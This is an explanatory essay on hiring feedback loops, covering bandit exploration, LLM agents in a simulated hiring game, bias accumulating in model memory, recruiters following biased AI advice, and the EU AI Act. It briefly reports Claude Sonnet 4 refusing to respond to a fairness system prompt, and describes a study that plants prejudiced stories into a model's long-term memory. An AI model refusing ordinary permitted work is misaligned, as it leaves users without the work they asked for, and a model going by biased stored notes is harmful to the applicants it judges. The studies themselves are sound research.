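The company then fills another 40 posts at these odds before any new results arrive. About 25 go to Tufas and two to Wekis. Because of the delay, every group is treated fairly in the first year, but a difference of two failures then affects all hiring in the second.

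A language model might not spread its hires evenly in the first year. When successes were rare in the hiring game, Llama 4 Maverick seemed to repeat its earlier choices when answering directly, and a model still waiting for results could do the same.

### What hiring tools learn from instead

Because information about job performance is scarce and slow to arrive, many tools learn from earlier decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment software, points out that records of clicks and applications mix up who saw whom, who wanted whom, and who was qualified. If a recruiter has never contacted a Weki doctor, the recruiter may have rejected Weki doctors' profiles, or the software may never have shown those profiles.

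*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used tool from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in the pymetrics database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

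The 50 employees are people whom the client once hired and has kept, so they carry some information about performance. The comparison group carries almost none, because a random person in the database might have been excellent at the job. If a client later picked its 50 from people hired on the software's advice, the software would be learning partly from its own choices. (The vendor also tried to remove group differences from each model, so the model wouldn't simply copy the makeup of the client's staff.)

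A newer design learns from recruiters. Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure Inference as Memory*, who work at LinkedIn, tested a hiring assistant on 30 simulated recruiters with five hiring projects each. The assistant stored which candidates a recruiter accepted or rejected and how candidates replied to messages. From these records, a model wrote general rules about what the recruiter really cared about. The researchers scored each set of rules by how often it predicted the recruiter's next decisions:

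$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{decisions predicted correctly}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

This score doesn't depend on how well anyone did the job. If a recruiter wrongly avoided Tufa doctors, an assistant would score best by learning to avoid them too. The experiment didn't test this, because its simulated recruiters cared only about location, skills, seniority, visa sponsorship and whether the work was remote. But it shows that a feedback loop can form before any performance reviews. An assistant that learns from recruiters' decisions gets feedback within days, and that feedback contains even less information than reviews do about who is good at the job.

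### Ten managers who share their results

Early luck differed from player to player in Toma City, so luck alone can't explain how a whole labor market comes to favor the same group. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) tested one possible explanation, that managers learn from one another's hires.

Each of their markets had ten managers and ten groups of candidates. In every round, each manager hired from one group and saw whether the hire succeeded. The managers worked alone in half of the markets and saw one another's choices and results in the other half. They were simulated learners using Thompson sampling, GPT-4o agents, or people recruited online. The 2,000 people who took part earned bonuses for good hires.

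In some markets one group was better than the rest, and in others all ten were equally good.

| Managers | Rounds | Extra reward from sharing when one group was best | Hires with sharing when all groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups got over half, and some got less than 1% |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | One group got about 80% |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | One group got over half of the last round's hires in more than 78% of trials |

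When one group was best, sharing helped the simulated learners find it about 170 rounds sooner. When the groups were equal, sharing didn't increase the reward but made the market far more unequal. Among GPT-4o agents that worked alone, each group got 5% to 15% of the hires.

Isolated managers can produce an even spread of hires overall even if each of them is unfair. If ten managers each hired only from a different group, the market would look balanced. Sharing gives all the managers the same evidence, so a few lucky early hires can lead them to favor the same groups, and a group that one manager neglects is less likely to be another's favorite.

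Gao and Bai argue that rational learning from shared results is enough to produce this inequality. Their simulated learners support the claim, because they weighed every result correctly and had no tendency to conform. The human evidence is less clear, because one participant reported watching what the others were voting for and following their lead, which is closer to copying than to weighing results. The GPT-4o agents received prepared summaries of the results, so miscounting is unlikely to explain their behavior, but copying could.

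Real employers rarely show one another their hiring results, but a vendor that pooled its clients' data could connect them in much the same way without the clients knowing. Bodigutla and colleagues kept each recruiter's memory separate, which would prevent this kind of sharing.

### Group effects that disappear under controls

Results from groups of language models warrant caution. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations of social behavior and found that 91% broke at least one of six rules of sound design. In 65% of cases, leading models recognized which social experiment they were in, and about half of the prompts pushed the agents towards a particular outcome.

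The auditors repeated five experiments with better controls. In one, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, which then appeared to explain why they believed fake news. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, a model tended to change its answer after reading how many others had chosen a different one. This effect shrank, and in some versions disappeared, when the model had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion.

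None of the five experiments was about hiring or stereotypes, but the last one resembles the GPT-4o part of Gao and Bai's study, where agents also received a summary of what others had done. Employers who shared results would probably use a summary too, so adding the control that removed the effect in the earlier experiment would make Gao and Bai's study less realistic. Simulated learners, which can't recognize a famous experiment, also produced inequality. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but the 80% figure for GPT-4o could depend on how the researchers presented the results.

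The audit gives more reason to doubt *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, which relies entirely on language models. Its agents all had the same 80% chance of success at every task, but they came to associate one another with particular roles. The association was stronger when an AI boss assigned the tasks (about 0.9 on the researchers' index) than when they were assigned at random (about 0.7).

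In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. When agents could not keep any points for themselves, the group name alone produced a median gap of about 6 points among the twelve models that showed a clear effect. Letting agents keep points was enough to reduce the gap to about 2.

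However, on 11 of 15 OpenAI models, agents who had first played ten rounds together favored their own group by a further 3.5 to 8 points, and they extended this to strangers with the same group name. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in these tests, but Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favored its own members. So even a model that starts out fair may pick up favoritism from the behavior in its records.

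### Biases stored in a model's memory

The hiring game took place in one long conversation, so a model without memory would start the next game with no beliefs about the Tufas. Many assistants now save notes from earlier conversations and retrieve those that seem relevant, so a belief can outlast the conversation that produced it.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined six models with three memory systems. In each run, a simulated user asked 100 exam-style questions. Another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced story, such as the user blaming some group for a setback at work. The rewritten questions could still be answered normally, and the memory system saved the whole exchange.

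Every 20 questions, the researchers paused the run and tested the model on decisions about people, drawn from a set of 3,776 scenarios. It might have to predict the salaries of candidates who differed only in race, for example, and give each a score from 0 to 100. If $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score of group $k$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $K$ groups, the measure of bias is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{s}_k-\bar{s})^2}.$$

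The measure is 0 when all groups get the same average score. If three groups score the same and a fourth scores 13 points lower, it is about 5.6.

With 30% of the questions rewritten, the rise in DeepSeek-V3.1's bias over 80 questions depended heavily on the memory system. It was 5.65 with one system, and 2.31 and 1.72 with the other two. Ma and colleagues report that the closed commercial models stayed fairly stable, although the bias of Claude Haiku 3, an old model, rose by 2.43 with one system. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, also changed little, perhaps because it is worse at picking up patterns from context.

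Prejudice about one kind of group often spread to others. When the stories concerned only one kind, such as religion or income, bias increased in about 70% of the comparisons involving a different kind. Stories about age were an exception and often reduced other biases.

An instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history did little to reduce bias. It worked better to have a separate model, with no memory of its own, inspect the stored notes and label the biased ones. With DeepSeek as the inspector, the increases for DeepSeek fell to 2.55, 1.05 and 0.98. With Llama 3.2 3B as the inspector, bias under the first memory system grew slightly more than with no inspection.

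The researchers planted the bias in users' stories, so the experiment shows that a memory can preserve and spread a prejudice, but not that a model would create one from its own hires. An inspector that looks for prejudiced opinions might also miss the kind of record that misled models in the hiring game. A note that an Aima doctor did badly is true and contains no prejudice. It misleads only because there are no notes about the Aima doctors who were never hired.

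### Recruiters who follow the recommendation

Most companies that use AI in hiring leave the decision to a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% rejected applicants without human review. A recruiter could in principle notice that the software keeps recommending the same kind of person and choose differently.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States. Each participant screened candidates for four of 16 jobs. The 16 jobs included well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and badly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped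 hide the study's purpose and identify participants who weren't paying attention.

Participants saw no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. Some participants saw the same levels of bias in the opposite direction.

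Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white candidate and two non-white candidates. The table shows how often people chose the majority-white option.

| Recommendations that favored white candidates | Majority white, well-paid jobs | Majority white, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
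| 50% (neutral) | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| None | 9% | 14% |

People followed moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They resisted severe bias slightly, but their choices still moved most of the way towards it.

The 90% figure overstates the effect on candidates, because even a majority-white choice included one person from the other group. With severe bias towards white candidates for well-paid jobs, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, and an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. The gap is still very large. American regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and here it was less than three-fifths.

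Following the advice was also fairly reasonable. The four candidates were equally good, so a recommendation could break a tie, and the software never recommended the unqualified person. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiters would pass over a clearly better candidate on the software's advice. The participants were online workers, many with little hiring experience, and they risked nothing by choosing badly. But a loop like the one in Toma City would start with ties, because the groups there were also equally good.

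Distrusting the software only partly protected people from its bias. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by about 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by about 49. Hiring experience, familiarity with AI and scores on an implicit association test made no clear difference.

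The University of Washington's news release reports that bias fell by 13% when participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. The order of the tasks did change how participants treated well-paid and badly paid jobs overall. The result justifies a larger trial, but employers don't yet have reason to rely on such tests.

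Recruiters who follow advice would be a particular problem for an assistant that learns from their decisions. Suppose the assistant recommends Rekus for medical posts and the recruiter agrees nine times out of ten. The 90% agreement score looks like evidence that the assistant has learned what the recruiter wants, though the recruiter may have had no preference until the assistant suggested one. The company's files would record these choices as human decisions, and anyone who later trained a tool on them couldn't easily tell where the preference came from. Bodigutla and colleagues' simulated recruiters followed their own hidden rules, so this couldn't happen in their experiment.

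### Biases that models already have

Current models also show biases in single hiring decisions, before they have any results to learn from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after this training. Afterwards, the models were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call back older applicants, and the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of that rise came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, but the share was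 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Similar patterns have affected real applicants screened by pymetrics, whose software is not a language model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions using the software were not recommended for any of them. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, this would have happened to about one applicant in 6,000 (though some applicants are weaker than others). Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the software recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the top group's rate. The researchers don't yet know why. Biases like these could decide the first few hires in a loop, and if many employers used similar models, their loops would tend to start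 in the same direction.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for screening applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service." Their developers must remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations," or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

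A tool that retrains itself on a client's latest hires clearly falls under this rule. It is less clear whether a language model with a memory does, because the Act doesn't define "continue to learn." In machine learning, the phrase usually means a system's parameters change, but a memory changes only the text the model reads.

The LinkedIn experiment shows that this distinction may matter little in practice. In one version, a model with fixed parameters wrote rules about a recruiter, checked them against the recruiter's decisions and revised them. In another, the researchers changed the parameters of the model that wrote the rules. Both versions produced written rules that guided the assistant's later judgments. Bodigutla and colleagues call both learning, although only the second could count as learning on a narrow reading of Article 15.

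No court has settled the question, but the broader reading seems better to me. Article 15 describes the danger that a system's outputs become its later inputs, which is what happens when a model saves its own decisions and reads them again. An introductory passage of the Act also describes adaptive systems as ones that can change while in use, without mentioning parameters. The main argument against this reading is that it could cover any program that looks things up in a growing database. One could answer that a database counts only if the system's own decisions help to fill it and then change how the system judges people.

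Other articles would cover part of the gap. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for possible bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to a vendor that trains each year's version on hires the previous version recommended. Article 14 requires developers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. In the Washington study, though, many people who thought poorly of the recommendations still followed them, so awareness alone may not help much.

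A company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants can also become the provider of a high-risk system. It then takes on the developer's duties itself, though it might assume they belong to whoever made the model.

These duties do not apply to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). A company that gives a hiring assistant a memory today could therefore collect more than a year of the assistant's decisions before Article 15 requires anyone to check how they affect later ones.

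## Rewarding exploration as a remedy

An employer can weaken a feedback loop by trying people it would otherwise pass over, but each trial uses up a vacancy. Researchers have therefore tested whether it helps to reward trying a neglected group. They have done this with people and language models playing the Toma City game, and with a real company's past applicants.

### People who earn more for variety

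Bai and colleagues ran the human test with 807 players. Some played the ordinary hiring game, and others played one of three altered versions. In the first, players earned a bonus for a varied set of hires and could see their total earnings throughout. In the second, success rates were much lower, but the instructions stayed the same. In the third, travel restrictions made two of the four groups unavailable in most rounds, so players often had to hire from a group they wouldn't have chosen.

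The table compares each altered version with the ordinary game. Higher entropy means players spread their hires more evenly. The last column shows how much closer together players rated the four groups on warmth and competence.

| Change to the game | Rise in entropy of hires | Fall in distance between ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for variety | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Lower success rates | 0.40 | 0.69 |
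| Groups unavailable at random | 0.32 | 0.29 |

In the main experiment, players who chose for themselves scored 0.48 lower than players who watched the mayor choose at random. The three changes raised scores by 67% to 84% of that difference. They also led players to divide imaginary new applicants more evenly.

Beliefs changed less reliably than hiring. The effects on hires were roughly 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for ratings. The original gap in ratings was about 0.34, so the bonus may have removed all of it, but the margin of error runs from 0.07 to 0.60. Lower success rates reduced the difference in ratings by more than the original gap. This may be partly because players who see nearly everyone fail have little reason to rate any group highly.

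These changes are hard to make in a real company. An employer can't make its applicants worse, but Bai and colleagues suggest assessing them with harder tasks. They expect some institutions to resist paying for demographic diversity, and they see ethical problems in excluding groups at random. Researchers could instead study events that have already restricted people's choices, such as pandemic travel bans.

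### Four prompts for language models

Wu and colleagues tested four ways of steering the models:

- a sentence in the opening message that asked the model to try to be fair
- a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions before the conversation starts, describing an assistant that values equality and fairness, among other things
- a description of Toma City as a place with a shared norm of valuing diversity
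- an extra bonus from the mayor for variety in hiring

The first three sometimes reduced the sorting of groups into jobs, but much less than the bonus did. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond after the system prompt about values, under both direct and chain-of-thought prompting. With the bonus, nearly every combination of model and prompt had a lower Stratification Index than both random assignment and people who played for the same bonus. Gemini was the exception and stayed biased.

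For each hire, the bonus was

$$\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired in that job category. The model earned this on top of the usual point for a good hire, and it earned it even if the hire failed.

Suppose the first medical job goes to an Aima, who does well. The model earns two points, one for the good hire and a bonus of $1/(1+0)=1$. The next opening is for a veterinarian, which is in the same category. Hiring a second Aima would bring a bonus of only $1/(1+1)=0.5$, while hiring a first Tufa would bring a bonus of 1. A manager who started with the flat beta curve used in Thompson sampling would now expect a 67% chance of success from the Aima and 50% from the Tufa. With the bonus, the Aima is worth $0.67+0.5=1.17$ points on average and the Tufa $0.5+1=1.5$. The bonus therefore leads the manager to hire the Tufa instead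 of the Aima.

If each category has ten openings, a model that spreads its hires as evenly as possible collects about 27 bonus points over a whole game, while one that fills each category from a single group collects about 12. The 15-point difference is large compared with the 36 points that good hires bring in on average.

### Why the bonus worked better than the appeals to fairness

Wu and colleagues conclude that models act on a value much more effectively when doing so earns a concrete, measurable reward. This makes sense in the hiring game, where a request to be fair doesn't specify whom to hire as a janitor. A model that picks the applicant it expects to do best may treat each decision as fair, because the sorting shows only across forty decisions. The request also leaves the scoring unchanged, so the model still earns points only for good hires. The bonus, by contrast, specifies what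 counts as variety and makes a neglected group more attractive in every round.

The experiment doesn't show that the payment itself mattered, though. The bonus prompt was also the only one of the four that described the desired behavior in any detail, including that the bonus would shrink each time the model hired from a group it had already used for that job. The messages after each hire had the same wording as in the ordinary game, so the models probably responded to this description rather than learning from the payments. A plain instruction to favor the groups hired least often for each kind of job might have worked just as well and would be a useful fifth prompt to test.

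A model that scores below random hiring must be rotating the groups more or less deliberately. This is a sensible response to the bonus, but it doesn't show what the model believes about the groups. Forty hires, however evenly spread, are also too few to show reliably which group is best.

### When variety costs good hires

The bonus rewards variety even when there is nothing left to learn, so it lowered the models' success rate when each group was suited to a hidden job category.

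The loss under this formula can be large. In the game where groups succeed 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of the time, a player who knows these rates and has ten openings in a category earns the most points by hiring three people from each of the two strongest groups and two from each of the others. That produces 33.4 good hires in forty, hardly more than the 33 from random hiring and well below the 36 available. If the best group succeeded 90% of the time and the others only 10%, the player would still give three jobs in ten to the weaker groups, and would make about 26 good hires instead of 36.

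Groups may perform differently in a given job, perhaps because of differences in education. An employer usually doesn't know whether they do, so it can't tell in advance whether such a bonus would correct a mistake or create one. Wu and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the bonus more generally. A better bonus would depend on how uncertain the employer is and would shrink as results came in.

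### A résumé screener that favors the unfamiliar

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a screener with a bonus of this kind. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 90% of the interviews didn't lead to a hire. Li and colleagues defined a good applicant as one who would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

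They trained two programs on the applicants from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview from the 39,947 who came later. Each program picked as many people as the recruiters had. One simply picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of a hire. The other used a version of UCB, the method that adds a bonus to options with few results. Its score for an applicant with features $X$, such as education, work history and race, was

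$$\hat{Y}(X)+1.96\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}(X-\bar{X})}.$$

Here $\hat{Y}(X)$ is the predicted chance of a hire, $\bar{X}$ is the average applicant, and $V$ measures how much the features vary in the data collected so far. The bonus is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways the data rarely cover.

To see how the bonus fades, suppose the program uses only one feature, a theater degree, and 130 of 2,600 past interviewees had one. The next theater graduate gets a bonus of about 17 percentage points, while everyone else gets less than 1. After interviews with another 390 theater graduates, the bonus falls to about 8 points. If theater graduates turn out to be poor hires, the program's prediction for them falls too, and it stops choosing them.

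| Who chose | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women | Interviewees the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Program that only predicted | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Program that also explored | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The program that only predicted gave them less than half as many interviews as the recruiters did, while the exploring program gave them more than twice as many. Their bonuses were only slightly larger on average than other applicants', but a small advantage can matter a lot when about one applicant in twenty gets an interview. The white share of interviews stayed at about a third, so Black and Hispanic applicants gained share mainly from Asian applicants, whose share fell from 57% to 43%.

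To make 100 hires at these rates, the company would need about 1,000 interviews if its recruiters chose the candidates, 370 if the exploring program did, and 310 if the program that only predicts did. On these estimates, exploration requires about 60 more interviews per 100 hires than prediction alone.

### Estimating interviews that never took place

The last column of the table is an estimate, because the company has no results for people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

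The exploring program and a model that imitated the recruiters' preferences each evaluated the people whom the company had interviewed and picked the half it rated highest. The company had hired 17% of the people whom only the exploring program picked and 6% of those whom only the imitating model picked.

To estimate the hire rates in the table for all applicants, the researchers weighted the known results by the chance of an interview. This method works only if the interviewees are as good as similar applicants whom the recruiters rejected.

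That seems plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and worked from nearly the same information as the programs. It can also be checked directly, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data didn't show, the applicants picked by stricter recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

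The researchers also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring program scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. Li and colleagues count this as further support, but the standard errors are so large that the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for better hiring therefore comes mainly from the other two methods.

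All of these methods use the company's own decisions as the measure of quality. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired and promotion records for 233. Those records showed no sign that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers, but they are too few to be conclusive.

### What exploration added

Most of the improvement over the recruiters came from better prediction, since the program that didn't explore had an even higher estimated hire rate. Exploration lowered that rate modestly but allowed the company to interview far more Black and Hispanic applicants. The study is weaker evidence that exploration corrects false beliefs, because Li and colleagues saw no sign that either program learned much over the 16 months.

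The 24.3% share may be higher than a company would see after several years, partly because the programs could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also chosen. If the exploring program picked fifty theater graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received only five results. Its uncertainty therefore stayed higher than it would in live use, and it kept exploring.

To study learning, Li and colleagues altered the data so that Black applicants gradually improved until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring program learned this much sooner than the other program, which rarely selected Black applicants and so got little data on their improvement. When the researchers instead made a minority group's applicants worse, the exploring program selected far fewer of them. Unlike a quota, exploration guarantees a group only a chance to be tested.

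### Discrimination law

The exploring program used race, ethnicity and gender in its scores. American regulators check whether employers treat applicants differently because of their group, and whether success rates differ greatly between groups. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A score that rises partly because an applicant is Black could count as different treatment, even if the purpose is to learn. Paying a recruiter extra for hiring from certain groups, as in Toma City, looks even harder to defend.

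Li and colleagues therefore tested a version without data on applicants' race, ethnicity or gender. It gave 14% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, still more than the recruiters did, and its estimated hire rate fell only slightly. But the Asian share rose to 63% and the white share fell to 23%. In the original version, Asian applicants had received small bonuses because their race was a very common feature. Without that data, their less common schools and jobs made them look unfamiliar. Hiding race should make the program easier to defend in court, but it also changes which applicants the program explores.

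Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which required the prediction-only program's choices to match the mix of applicants. The estimated hire rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They explain that applications arrive continuously, so the quota forced the program to pick about one Black or Hispanic person from every hundred applicants, whether that batch was strong or weak.

This can't be the whole explanation. The quota moved only about 14% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, so even if the company had hired none of them, the rate would have dropped only to around 27%. The quota must also have changed which applicants the program picked within the other groups, or else the estimate is very noisy. Either way, the result is poor evidence that quotas in general lower the rate this much.

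### Who pays for the experiment

Li and colleagues' program explores at the interview stage, where mistakes do fairly little harm. An unsuccessful applicant loses some time, and the company loses a few hours of its employees' work. In Toma City, exploring means hiring someone. A real person hired partly because the employer knew little about their group might have left a secure job to take the post. If the hire goes badly, that person is out of work, and the failure counts against the next applicant from the same group.

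Exploration also takes a place from the applicant who would otherwise have had it, and the employer bears a loss now in return for information that is useful only later. Li and colleagues point out that a single company might profit by finding good people whom its competitors overlook. If every company used the same method, they would compete for those people and each would gain less. That competition would be good for the applicants, but it gives each employer less reason to explore.

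### When the performance reports are biased too

Another difficulty arises if the results of exploration are distorted. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a company in which employees judge later hires and favor those who resemble them. In the model, a group's reported performance is its true performance multiplied by a factor that grows with the group's share of past hires.

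Suppose the factor is that share. The true success rate is 60% for Tufas and 40% for Aimas, but Aimas make up 70% of the staff. The average report is then $0.4\times0.7=0.28$ for Aimas and $0.6\times0.3=0.18$ for Tufas. Aimas will look like the better group whenever they hold more than 60% of the jobs, and each new Aima hire increases their lead.

UCB can't reliably escape this. Its bonus makes up for having few reports about the Tufas, but the reports it then collects are unfair. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can keep losing good hires at a constant rate, however long it runs. They also simulated 20,000 rounds with these two success rates. UCB usually favored the worse group when that group started with a large share of the staff, and sometimes even when the better group had the head start.

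A different kind of exploration does work in their model. The company hires equally from every group, compares the reports, drops any group whose reports are clearly worse, and repeats this with the rest. Hiring equally brings the groups' shares of the staff closer together, so the bias lowers all their reports by nearly the same factor and the best group gets the highest reports. Faw and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

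Exploration can still be very slow. With four groups of equal size and the same bias as above, true success rates of 90% and 85% would appear as 22.5% and about 21%. Telling them apart with the statistical test used earlier would take about 17,000 hires from each group, instead of 680 without the bias. Knowing the exact size of the bias wouldn't solve the problem, because scaling the reports back up also magnifies the random variation in them.

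Hiring each group equally often also works only if reviewers are equally biased toward groups of equal size. If reviewers marked Tufas down no matter how many worked at the company, exploration would not correct the reports. The company would then need a measure of performance that doesn't rely on reviewers' opinions.
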